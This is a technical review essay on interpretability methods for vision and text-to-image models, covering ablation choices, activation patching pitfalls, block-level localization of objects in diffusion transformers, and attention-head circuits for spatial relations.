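The model needs something that resembles a register in the register positions, but another picture's registers will do. A researcher who only zeroed the registers would wrongly conclude that they hold information the model cannot do without. The larger DINOv3, with 86 million parameters, behaved the same way. Zeroing cut its classification score from 73.3% to 36.8%, while each of the other replacements gave 73.4%.

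The gentler replacements barely changed the patch features in DINOv3, which had a cosine similarity of 0.998 or more with the originals, perhaps because the model's registers differ little from one picture to the next. The older DINOv2 with registers is a better test of whether classification holds up when the features do change. Its similarity fell to about 0.95, yet classification accuracy stayed between 67.0% and 67.8%, compared with 67.3% for the untouched model and 48.4% with zeros.

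Two controls help to interpret the result. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered the small models' classification accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so zeros are not equally harmful everywhere. Replacing the summary token with its average across images dropped accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories. But the classifier reads that token, so giving every image the same average was bound to give every image the same answer. The second control is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Parodi and colleagues' claim that the summary token's content is specific to each image.

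The register experiments also leave open whether their result extends to generation. In a text-to-image model, the obvious place to try the same four replacements is the fixed formatting tokens around the prompt, which, like registers, have little meaning of their own.

Zeroing a register's whole vector after every block is harsher than zeroing one head's output, which leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. Li and Janson's figures show that even the milder version can greatly exaggerate a component's importance.

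### Choosing a replacement during denoising

A DINO model needs one average per layer. An image generator needs one per block and per denoising step, because its activations change as the noise turns into a picture. For N reference runs, the mean for head h in block l, at token i and step t, is

μ(l, h, i, t) = (1/N) · Σₙ aₙ(l, h, i, t).

Each step needs its own average, because an average over all steps would be wrong at nearly every one and could bring back the damage it was meant to prevent. The prompted and unprompted passes of classifier-free guidance also need separate averages. For Qwen-Image's 60 blocks and a 50-step sampler, that makes 60 × 50 × 2 = 6,000 sets of averages.

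Even a correct average can be an unusual activation. Suppose each activation has a shared part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 4 that points in a different direction for each picture. Each activation then has length 5, but over many pictures the varying parts cancel and the average has length 3. Resampling avoids this problem because every donor value occurred in an actual run. However, a donor run drawing a banana may insert a banana, so the experimenter has to use many donors and check what appears in each picture.

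Activations from a run with an empty prompt are a more natural replacement, and using them is a form of counterfactual ablation. One of the two ways to get them is to generate a complete picture from an empty prompt and save the activations. In Qwen-Image, that run produces a human portrait, so a portrait in the ablated picture may come from the replacement activations rather than from the model falling back on its default.

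The other way uses classifier-free guidance. At each step the sampler already runs the apple's current latent through the network with an empty prompt. An image-token activation from that pass differs from the prompted one only because of the text, and saving it requires no extra pass. Copying it into the prompted pass removes the prompt's contribution at this step and leaves the half-finished picture's. At step 1 the prompt's contribution is all that separates an apple from the default, but at later steps the replacement also contains information about the half-finished apple. This method does not work for samplers that run without guidance, and it is awkward for text tokens, since an empty prompt has fewer of them.

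Comparing several replacements is more informative than finding a perfect one. If zeroing a head's output destroys the apple, but substituting an average or values from other runs does not, the apple depends on the head producing some output, but not on anything specific to apples. If all three replacements remove the apple and leave the rest of the picture coherent, the head probably carried something specific to the apple. Li and colleagues silenced heads in Qwen-Image, and the whole picture broke up. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages would help show whether the heads draw the object or whether the missing output itself caused the damage.

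### Blocking attention or replacing the value

An experimenter can remove a single token's influence on a head by blocking attention to the token, or by leaving the attention weights alone and replacing the token's value vector. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, did both in Stable Diffusion 3 to test whether the model needs its most-attended tokens. They blocked a token by subtracting 10,000 from its attention score before the softmax, and they replaced its value with zeros, the mean of other tokens' values, or a blend of that mean and the original value.

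Blocking has a side effect. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so the weight that the blocked token held goes to the others. If the token b had weight A(b), every other weight becomes

A′(j) = A(j) / (1 − A(b)).

Suppose an image token gives 60% of its attention to the token to be blocked, 30% to "apple" and 10% to "An". Blocking the first token also increases the influence of the other two, because their weights are multiplied by 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, to 75% for "apple" and 25% for "An".

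Zeroing the token's value instead of blocking it leaves the other tokens' weights at 30% and 10%. The head's output points in the same direction as after blocking but is 2.5 times shorter. The value vector determines which method is closer to "removing the token". If that vector was already near zero, the head was contributing little at this image token. Zeroing the value would change almost nothing, while blocking would multiply the head's contribution by 2.5. Replacing the value with an average keeps the weights and the approximate size of the output, so it is usually the mildest of the three.

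The multiplier grows quickly as the blocked tokens' share of attention rises. In the Qwen-Image head that gives 99.8% of its attention to five formatting tokens, blocking all five would multiply the remaining weights by about 500, and the head's output would come entirely from tokens that had shared the last 0.2%. The multiplier also differs between image tokens, so blocking one text token can amplify the remaining weights far more in one part of the picture than in another.

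Replacing a value also changes attention further down the network, because later heads compute their queries and keys from the altered residual stream. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) prevents this with pattern-preserving ablation, which records all attention weights in an intact run and forces the ablated run to use them. In that study, the method gave similar results to ordinary zeroing. In an image generator, the recorded weights would fit less well at each step, because they were computed from the intact run's latent, which differs from the ablated run's.

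### When a plausible patch takes the wrong route

Copying a real activation from a real run avoids the worst of these problems, but only if the experimenter copies all of it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof that combining parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. If the natural activations fill a circle of radius r, copying the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost one, (r, 0), into the top one, (0, r), gives (r, r), which lies r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. They call this divergence harmless if later layers ignore it, and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use.

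Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how that can fool an experimenter who copies a single direction in an activation, hoping to find the direction that encodes some property. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- h₁ = x, which the output ignores.
- h₂ = 0 for every input, though the output would add 2 · h₂.
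- h₃ = x, which the output adds.

Without patching, only h₃ contributes to the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch fully reproduces the output of the run on 5 without changing h₃. It does this by using the variation in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to change h₂, which is always 0 without patching. Copying h₁ and h₂ whole would have given (5, 0, 1) and left the output at 1.

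The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in one feed-forward layer that would shift the model towards the wrong name. Patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they discarded the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores, the figure fell to 13.5%. When they patched the whole layer, the preference grew by 8%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it removed 140.7% of the preference, compared with 127.5% without its disconnected part and 123.6% for the whole stream. A figure above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name. They argue that the residual stream is safer because everything earlier blocks have written at that token has to pass through it.

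In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units, which a method should be able to find. They also doubt the GPT-2 evidence, because the direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half is worth explaining even if it seldom flips the answer alone.

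Wu and colleagues' most technical objection is that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they remove the ignored part of the h₃ direction, and the patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5. The result drops because the remaining part is shorter than the original direction. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again, but so does rescaling the remaining part of the misleading direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, and the comparison with the whole layer in GPT-2 is better evidence.

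Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the dispute easier to test by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt unless a patch switched them on, so Liu and Chen knew which patches succeeded by using them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", directions found by gradient descent used the three most visible kinds of planted pathway in 81% to 100% of their successes. Measuring the distance from a patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour did not expose these cases, because on this task the wrongly successful patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

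Full patches did much better. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no successful full patch that depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. The same check detected 80% to 94% of the visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of the planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

That blind spot matters for the apple and banana. Copying the outputs of 260 of Qwen-Image's 1,440 heads from the banana run fully patches each of those heads but only partially patches the network. The copied outputs and the initial inputs to the unpatched heads all occurred in real runs, but no ordinary run combined them.

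## Which transformer blocks does an object depend on?

Blocks are the obvious unit to start with because there are few of them (even Qwen-Image has only 60), and changing one avoids mixing activations from hundreds of separately patched heads. But the results are hard to compare because researchers change different things about a block and describe the outcome in the same words. "The object depends on block 5" can mean that the image becomes incoherent when the block is removed, or only that information from the prompt has to reach the image tokens there.

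### The search in U-Nets

Before diffusion transformers, most text-to-image models used a U-Net, a network of convolution and attention layers that shrinks the image grid and then enlarges it again. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied restoring patches to one of these models, Stable Diffusion v1-5. They added random noise to the embedding of the word that named the object, so that the picture no longer followed the caption. Then they restored one layer at a time from a clean run, at every denoising step, and used CLIP similarity to measure how well the new picture matched the original caption. A layer counted as having restored the object if the similarity was above a threshold, which they set using human ratings of a small set of pictures. Their 168 object captions put everyday things, such as apples and bananas,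 in places such as a kitchen or a forest.

Many of the U-Net's 70 layers passed. They were spread throughout the network, with more of them in the part that enlarges the grid. Which layers passed depended on the attribute. For example, restoring the first self-attention layer brought back an artistic style but not an object. Surprisingly, most of the cross-attention layers, which bring the text into the U-Net, did not pass. Basu, Zhao and colleagues concluded that much of the model's visual knowledge is in its convolution and self-attention layers.

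Activations saved partway through denoising also carry the partly generated image, so copying them at every step may restore an apple simply by transferring that image into a run that never had one. This explanation fits well with the finding that some layers restored the image even after the researchers had added noise to the entire text embedding. The experiment shows that information about an apple can pass through these layers, but not that they store what an apple looks like.

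The text encoder avoids this problem because it runs once, before denoising. Of its 24 layers (12 self-attention and 12 feed-forward), only the first self-attention layer restored the object, and only at the last token of the object's name.

That result did not generalise far. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the same single layer in Stable Diffusion v2-1, but no such layer in SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder instead. They concluded that one decisive layer appears only when a single CLIP encoder is used alone. Qwen-Image reads its prompts with a vision-language model, so there is no reason to expect a decisive layer there. Tracing the image networks also gave inconsistent results across models. It marked about 5% of SDXL's layers and found nothing strong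 in DeepFloyd.

So Basu, Rezaei and colleagues changed the method. Every cross-attention layer in a U-Net normally receives the same text vectors, so they could give a few layers the text of a different prompt while the rest kept the original. If the object disappears, its name had to enter through those few layers. They tried every run of m adjacent layers and increased m until some run removed the object. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers and needed m = 5, which gives 66 runs to test. Testing every set of five layers, adjacent or not, would have required 12,103,014 tests.

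Two layers starting at layer 6 were enough to control objects in Stable Diffusion v1-5, and five starting at layer 15 were enough in SDXL, where style entered from layer 45. OpenJourney, which has the same architecture as v1-5 but was trained further on other pictures, had its object layers in the same place. However, a model need not have a fixed set of layers for a whole category. In DeepFloyd, the control layers depended on the prompt, with "The British Monarch" entering from layer 6 and "The President of the United States" from layer 12.

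Cross-attention looked unimportant in the restoring experiment and decisive in the replacement experiment. These results are compatible because replacing the prompt locates where the network reads the object's name, while restoring an activation can succeed anywhere that information about the object passes through afterwards.

### Ranking blocks by what a word adds

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, applied prompt replacement to diffusion transformers and ranked the blocks instead of searching over adjacent layers. They built a dataset of prompts about 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 landmarks, as well as artistic styles and unsafe content. Each prompt is paired with a neutral version, so "the Batman walking through a desert" becomes "a character walking through a desert". For each animal, they used 20 prompts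 to rank the blocks and 30 others to test the ranking. The dataset has no fruit category, and animals are the closest match to the apple and the banana because a celebrity or a character is a particular individual.

The ranking uses a quantity called attention contribution. For text token j and image token i, it is

cont(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ Aₕ(i, j) · W_O,ₕ vₕ(j) ‖,

where h runs over the heads in the block and the bars denote the length of the vector. This is the size of what one text token adds to one image token, once the heads' contributions have reinforced or cancelled one another. Zarei and colleagues average it over image tokens, prompts and noise samples, then take the K blocks where the target's own tokens score highest.

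Unlike an attention map, this measure takes the value vectors into account, but it captures only the length of the vector a block adds. A long vector could still contain little information specific to Batman, or later blocks might not use it.

The ranking therefore needs a causal test. Zarei and colleagues generated pictures from the original prompts while giving the top K blocks the neutral text. In PixArt-α, this only requires swapping the text input to those blocks' cross-attention layers. In FLUX, the text vectors change from block to block, so the researchers ran the model on both prompts and replaced the vectors entering the chosen blocks with those from the neutral run. They then used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether the target was still in the picture.

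The three models differed considerably. In SANA, which has 10 blocks, the highest-ranked blocks for most targets fell in a narrow band. They were more scattered across PixArt's 28 blocks, although a few recurred. FLUX has 57 blocks, and replacing the text in two of them noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. Animals were harder to remove from FLUX than characters, celebrities or landmarks. Their LLaVA score fell much less as K grew, and Zarei and colleagues infer that FLUX encodes animals more diffusely.

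The results do not rule out another explanation. A picture stops showing Albert Einstein as soon as the face is somewhat wrong, but a buffalo with the wrong horns is still a buffalo. If the text in each block contributed a little detail, replacing it in a few blocks would remove Einstein and leave the buffalo, even if the model spread both over its blocks in the same way. FLUX's pooled prompt vector may also help preserve the buffalo, since the vector stays the same when the text tokens are replaced. Swapping "buffalo" for "giraffe" instead of "an animal" would be a better test, because a successful swap would then have to produce a giraffe. Whatever the explanation, anyone studying apples should expect a result like the one for animals, which is much less tidy than the one for Batman.

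Joint attention further complicates the FLUX results. Unless the experimenter restores the original text after each chosen block, neutral text inserted early also reaches later blocks that were not chosen. Replacing the text at two blocks may then be enough to remove a character because the neutral text has in effect reached many more. PixArt does not have this problem, so its results are better evidence about individual blocks.

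Zarei and colleagues checked the ranking against a brute-force search in PixArt at K = 6. The search tried all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first.

| Blocks given neutral text | CLIP score | Drop from 0.2255 |
|---|---|---|
| Six highest-ranked | 0.2061 | 0.0194 |
| Best window of six | 0.2023 | 0.0232 |

The ranking achieved 84% of the best window's drop with about one twenty-eighth of the computation, which is a respectable result for a shortcut. But the exhaustive search covered only adjacent blocks. The ranking could pick any of the 376,740 possible sets of six blocks from 28, yet it did worse than the best of the 28 windows. The comparison also omits the drop for an average window, so it is hard to say how much better the ranking is than an arbitrary choice. The targets were artistic styles, so the experiment did not test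 objects.

Targets within one category can differ a lot in how many blocks they depend on. In PixArt, replacing the text in four blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles, but removing Van Gogh's took about 12.

### Skipping a block altogether

Replacing a block's text leaves the block running. A more drastic test skips the block, so that the residual stream passes unchanged from the block before it to the block after it. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, did this to each of FLUX's blocks in turn, using 64 prompts that each described one main object. They defined a block's vitality as

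vitality(l) = 1 − average of d(full picture, picture without block l),

where d is DINOv2 similarity.

The *Stable Flow* supplement (2025) identifies blocks 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56, counting from 0, as the ten most vital. They are spread throughout the network, and skipping them does different kinds of damage. Without block 0, the model produces only noise. Skipping block 18 changes the image's overall structure and the identity of its subject, while skipping block 56 mainly changes texture and fine detail. Skipping block 5 or 52 makes little difference.

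Block 18 looks like the most promising place to look for what maintains the apple's identity. Removing it also produced a higher variance in similarity across pictures than removing any other block except block 0. Some pictures evidently changed much less than others, but an average over 64 prompts doesn't show whether those pictures had anything in common.

The list is fairly robust. Avrahami and colleagues repeated the ranking with three other similarity measures, and eight of the ten blocks appeared every time. However, all four measures capture how much the picture changed, not what is in it. In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) shrank the average of all the image tokens' vectors at each chosen block during the early denoising steps, leaving each token's deviation from that average unchanged. Layouts changed substantially, but the pictures still matched their prompts almost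 as well. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the CLIP score on prompts made from ImageNet categories fell from 0.295 to 0.290. Such a change of layout would raise a block's vitality score even though the object was still there.

The editing method in *Stable Flow* gives a more direct reason not to equate vital blocks with object blocks. Avrahami and colleagues generate the original and edited versions of a picture side by side, and give the edited version the original's image keys and values in the vital blocks. This preserves the background well, but a new prompt can still turn the subject into a hedgehog or a shark. If the image keys and values in those blocks were enough to fix what kind of thing the picture shows, the subject should have stayed the same.

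*QK-Edit* (2026) applies skipping to the video generator HunyuanVideo, one block at a time, and again finds uneven effects. Skipping some blocks changes the video a great deal, while skipping the twenty-second of its single-stream blocks, which process text and video tokens together, makes no visible difference. Skipping only the attention in a block rearranges the scene, whereas skipping only the feed-forward network has a negligible effect. These comparisons rest on looking at sample videos, so they can suggest hypotheses but can't rank the blocks.

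An unchanged picture is weak evidence in any case, because another block may have made up for the missing one.

### Removing the block or only its text

The most systematic comparison of these interventions is by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TexTailor*, who first released the work in January. They took Stable Diffusion 3.5 (38 blocks), FLUX (57) and Qwen-Image (60) and did three things to each block separately:

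- They removed the block by skipping it.
- They disabled its text by setting the text vectors to zero.
- They enhanced its text by doubling the text vectors.

They ran 633 prompts with five noise seeds each and had a vision-language model answer questions about every picture.

The pattern of important blocks differed among the three operations, even within the same network. Removing blocks did the most harm near the beginning and end and relatively little in the middle, with a few exceptions such as block 18 in FLUX, which *Stable Flow* had also singled out. That block is at the point where FLUX stops using separate weights for text and image tokens, which Li, Yang and colleagues suggest as one possible reason for its importance. Disabling text did more harm than removing the whole block, especially in about the first 20 blocks. Doubling the text improved the results at some blocks. In Qwen-Image,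 nearly all changes to the middle blocks did little harm, and the damage came mainly from changes to the first or last few.

It seems odd that taking away a block's text should do more damage than taking away the block. The reason becomes clearer if we write out what leaves the block. Call the image tokens x and the text tokens c, and let f and g be what the block adds to each. If the experimenter doesn't put the original text back afterwards, the next block receives:

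| Operation | Image tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | x + f(x, c) | c + g(x, c) |
| Remove the block | x | c |
| Disable its text | x + f(x, 0) | g(x, 0) |
| Double its text | x + f(x, 2c) | 2c + g(x, 2c) |
| Insert neutral text n | x + f(x, n) | n + g(x, n) |

Removal leaves the prompt intact, so every later block still has access to the word "apple". Disabling deletes the prompt from the residual stream, so the following blocks receive only g(x, 0), which is what the block can reconstruct from the image tokens. Zeroing the text at block 3 therefore deprives almost the entire network of the prompt, while zeroing it at block 50 affects only the last few blocks. Early blocks would look more important on this test even if all blocks used the text equally.

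Li, Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that early blocks render the core meaning and late blocks refine the details. The disabling experiment is weak evidence for this, though the conclusion may well be right, and skipping block 56 in FLUX did mostly affect detail. Qwen-Image's sensitivity in its last few blocks needs another explanation, since few later blocks remain to be deprived of information. Zeros are an unnatural input, as the register experiments showed, and few blocks remain to repair damage done near the end.

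Qwen-Image's tolerance for zeroed text in its middle blocks is more useful. If zeroing the text at block 30 also removes it from the next thirty blocks, the image must receive the text information it needs in the first thirty. Copying "banana" text into the second half of the network should then leave the apple unchanged, which is easy to test.

Blocks in these models normalise each token's vector before attention, which cancels most of the effect of doubling the text, so f(x, 2c) is nearly the same as f(x, c). If the text is doubled before that step, the main effect is in later blocks, because the original text is now twice as large relative to everything they add to it. An improvement after doubling the text at block 7 would then mean that later blocks were altering the text too much, and would be little evidence about block 7 itself.

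This would also explain why multiplying the text by 1.5 at five chosen FLUX blocks raised the model's score for correct colours from 0.732 to 0.780, while doing so at every block lowered it to 0.236. Over 57 blocks, a factor of 1.5 compounds to about ten billion, so anything the blocks add to the text would be negligible by comparison.

The choice of blocks also mattered less than one might hope. Li, Yang and colleagues tried the same factor on five random blocks of FLUX:

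| Score | Unmodified | Five random blocks | Five chosen blocks | Share of the gain from random blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.732 | 0.762 | 0.780 | 63% |
| Shape | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.548 | 29% |
| Position | 0.294 | 0.312 | 0.328 | 53% |

The chosen blocks (2, 7, 12, 17 and 22) did better every time, but more than half of the improvement in colour and position required no knowledge of which blocks matter. Of these, only 2 and 17 are on the *Stable Flow* list of vital blocks, although both studies used the same model.

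None of these scores measures object identity. The colour question comes closest, because the vision-language model had to answer "no" if an object had the wrong colour or was not visible. A green apple and a missing apple both count as failures to draw a red apple. Recording these two failures separately would make the existing experiment a test of which blocks the apple depends on.

*QK-Edit* blocks attention between text and image tokens by direction instead of by transformer block. In FLUX, zeroing attention from image tokens to text tokens left the model unable to produce a proper picture, while zeroing attention from text tokens to image tokens changed almost nothing. Text positions in a joint-attention model can accumulate information about the picture, but this evidence suggests that FLUX does not need them to do so. The demonstration is small, and it leaves open whether particular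 kinds of object need information to pass through the text positions.

### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Researchers often support a claim about location by using it. If a block holds the apple, then changing the weights of that block ought to be a good way to change the apple. Basu, Zhao and colleagues did this with the one decisive layer in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They replaced its output matrix W₀ with the matrix W that minimises

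Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W₀‖².

Here kᵢ is the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token of the unwanted concept, and vᵢ is the output that the original matrix gives for a substitute, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". The second term keeps the matrix close to its old value. The problem has an exact solution that takes less than a second to compute, and the edited model stopped drawing the concept. The same edit failed when Basu, Zhao and colleagues applied it to the encoder's other eleven self-attention layers. The experiment is convincing because these failures show that the edit does not work in every layer.

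In language models, editing a fact works at nearly any layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete correctly, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They used restoring patches to trace which layers carried each fact, then overwrote the fact at various layers with an editing method called ROME. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest traces.

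The tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13).

These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably came from the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' further experiments are better evidence. They used four editing methods on five kinds of problem, including erasing a fact, which is the nearest equivalent to making an apple disappear. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but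 tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Their explanation is that a strong edit at one layer can override the information about a fact that has accumulated at other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing measures where the information is during a normal run, while editing measures where an intervention can change the output. An edit's success or failure therefore does not prove whether the information was at the edited layer.

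The text-encoder result contradicts this less sharply than it seems to. Basu, Zhao and colleagues compared layers on average across many concepts and found one that stood out on both tests. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts the best place to edit it, which can't be tested in an encoder where the same layer is decisive for every concept.

Zarei and colleagues ran the main test of this kind in a diffusion transformer. They taught PixArt to draw a specific subject, such as one particular dog, from a few photographs. They ranked the blocks for the subject's general class and fine-tuned only the top 9 of 28. The resulting model followed new prompts more faithfully than a fully fine-tuned one and kept more of its ability to draw huskies and golden retrievers. They also removed artists' styles by fine-tuning only five blocks, which was about as thorough as full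 fine-tuning and used about 30% less memory.

This is a useful engineering result, but it shows only that fine-tuning nine blocks is enough to teach the model a new dog, not that dogs depend on those blocks. Fine-tuning fewer weights should leave more of the model undisturbed whichever blocks they are in, and the only comparison was with fine-tuning all of them. Given how much five random blocks achieved in FLUX, nine random blocks might well be nearly as effective here. Learning a particular dog also differs from drawing dogs in general, which the model could already do before the training.

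Fine-tuning nine random blocks and fine-tuning the nine lowest-ranked blocks would provide the missing comparisons. A sharper test, in the spirit of Hase and colleagues, would make use of how the ranking varies with the target. If the blocks ranked highest for buffaloes were better for erasing buffaloes than the blocks ranked highest for penguins, and the reverse held for penguins, the ranking would contain information about where PixArt handles each animal, and not only about which blocks are easy to train.

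## Can a single attention head be responsible for an object?

Each block in Qwen-Image contains 24 attention heads and a feed-forward network, so after finding an important block, we still don't know which of these components is responsible. The results of a search through them are hard to check in a large generator because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators on a task simple enough to analyze.

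The 10,000 training pictures each show two different shapes (circle, square or triangle) on a grey background, one red and one blue. Captions such as "red square is above blue circle" give the shapes, their relative positions and sometimes their colours. An object's identity here is therefore which of the three shapes it is. The largest model has 12 blocks with 12 cross-attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. It follows the PixArt design, so text can affect the image only through those heads.

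Wang and colleagues trained this model with different text encoders. One gives every word a fixed random vector plus a signal for its position in the caption. It never mixes the words' vectors, so only the vector for "square" contains information about the square. Another is T5, a pretrained language model in which each word's vector also includes information from the rest of the caption. On captions in the main training format, the model got the spatial relation right 84% of the time with the random vectors and 81% of the time with T5.

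### Shortlisting the heads

To find candidates, Wang and colleagues condensed more than 10 million attention maps with a method they call attention synopsis. For each of 96 captions, they generated 49 pictures in 14 denoising steps and located the shapes in the finished pictures. They also sorted the caption's words into categories, such as shape words and relation words. At each step, a head's score for one region and one category is

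Σᵢ Σⱼ M(i) · A(i, j) · N(j),

where A(i, j) is the attention that image token i pays to word j, M marks the image tokens in the region, and N marks the words in the category. Averaging over steps gives one number per head, and the whole model fits in a 12 by 12 grid.

With random word vectors, the grid had clear peaks. L2H8 (head 8 in block 2, counting from 0) dominated the attention from the first-named shape to the relation word, while a few heads shared that role for the second-named shape. L4H3 stood out for attention from each shape to its own shape word, regardless of where the shape was in the picture or which shape the caption named first.

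Wang and colleagues also screened heads from their weights alone, without generating any pictures. Each image token starts with a vector p(s) that encodes its position s in the grid. For a relation word with vector r, a head's attention scores before the softmax are approximately

Φ(s) = (W_Q p(s)) · (W_K r),

up to a constant. If a head places things "above", Φ should rise steadily towards the top of the grid. The screening compares each head's map with this ideal slope, using the cosine similarity after subtracting the means, and averages the result over the eight relations.

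This screening works for relations because an experimenter can specify in advance what "above" should look like on an empty grid. No such template exists for "square", let alone "apple", so the screening can find heads that place objects but not heads that determine what the objects are. Attention synopsis can be used to look for both kinds of head, but it only summarizes attention maps, so it can identify only candidates.

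### One head for where, another for what

L2H8 is active from the first step, when the image is still pure noise. Its attention to the relation word is strongest in the part of the grid where the first-named shape belongs. L4H3 becomes active at about steps 4 to 8, when image tokens where the square will form attend to "square" and those where the circle will form attend to "circle". Wang and colleagues propose a two-stage circuit in which L2H8 adds a position mark to the image tokens, and L4H3 then uses the mark to supply the right outline in the right place.

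They tested both heads by removing a single head's attention to the relevant words. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from how they drew and scored the pictures:

| Attention removed | Score | Intact | Ablated | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2H8 to relation words | Correct relation | 67% | 33% | about 30% |
| L4H3 to shape words | Both shapes present | 90% | 76% | about 33% |

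Ablating any other single head had little effect on either score. The 30% figure assumes the lenient scoring that Wang and colleagues describe for their main results, which accepts a shape that is above and to the left when the caption asks for "above". Under that rule, L2H8 was nearly indispensable for the relation. Under their stricter rule, guessing would succeed only one time in eight, so the remaining 33% would mean that the model had kept part of the ability.

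Ablating L4H3 did much less damage. There are only three possible pairs of shapes, so a model that drew two different shapes at random would be right a third of the time. The ablation lowered the score by 14 percentage points, about a quarter of the 57-point gap between chance and the intact score. This drop is consistent with the right shape information still arriving in three quarters of the pictures and the model guessing in the rest.

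That information must have come through other heads. With random word vectors, only the vector for "square" specifies that shape, and it can enter the network only through cross-attention. The scoring may overrate the ablated model slightly, because the software counts the corners of each outline and labels anything with more than four a circle. A misshapen blob would therefore pass whenever the caption specifies a circle. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the 76%.

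Wang and colleagues take the negligible effects of the other ablations as evidence of a highly concentrated circuit. This is reasonable for L2H8, but backup heads that partly cover for L4H3 would produce the same pattern. Heads in these small models can share a task, since in a version with a CLIP encoder, ablating two placement heads together did far more damage than ablating either alone. L4H3 is the most important single head for shape in this model, but ablating it usually leaves the shapes intact.

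To test the link between the two heads, Wang and colleagues combined L2H8's output with the position vectors and gave the result to L4H3 in place of the image tokens. L4H3 then attended to "square" selectively from the marked positions. The pattern was weak when they used the position vectors alone.

So L2H8's mark is enough to direct L4H3's attention, at least outside the running network. The test leaves out everything else that the blocks add to the image tokens, and it produces an attention map rather than an image. Path patching would be a stronger test. The experimenter would remove L2H8's output from L4H3's queries, leave it in place for every other component, and check whether the square still appeared in the position given in the caption.

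### A different encoder moves the information

With T5, the attention synopsis showed no clear relation head. Wang and colleagues then stopped the image tokens from attending to one caption word at a time. Masking the relation word or the colour words made little difference, but masking the second shape word reduced the accuracy of the shapes, their colours and their relation by 50%. T5 had evidently copied information about the whole scene into that word's vector.

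Masking the first shape word reduced relation accuracy by only 15%. A picture can pass the relation test only if both shapes are present in the right colours, so the first shape must usually have appeared even though no image token could attend to its name. If someone masked "apple" in a prompt for an apple beside a banana and still got the apple, that would therefore not show that the network had stored apples in its weights, because the encoder might have copied information about the apple into the token for "banana".

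To see what information the second shape word carried, Wang and colleagues modelled its vector as a sum of four parts: its own shape, its own colour, the other shape and the relation. After they accounted for the other parts, the relation explained 12.1% of the variance in T5's output. The transformer's own input layer had learned to amplify the relation, raising its share to 21.3%, while the share of the word's own shape fell from 37.5% to 14.9%.

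They also changed the relation directly by subtracting the part for "lower left" from the second shape word's vector and adding three times the part for "lower right". In their examples, the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. This is good causal evidence that the word's vector can control the layout, although the factor of three makes the change stronger than a real caption would.

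Screening with the relation part of that vector picked out a different head, L3H7, which produced the expected slopes across the grid. The same kind of head can therefore depend on a different word. This arrangement was easily disrupted in the T5 version, where adding "the" before the second shape reduced relation accuracy from 81% to 50%. In the version with random vectors, relation accuracy rose from 84% to 86%. The T5 version's shape accuracy rose from 86% to 92%, so the added word disrupted only the objects' positions.

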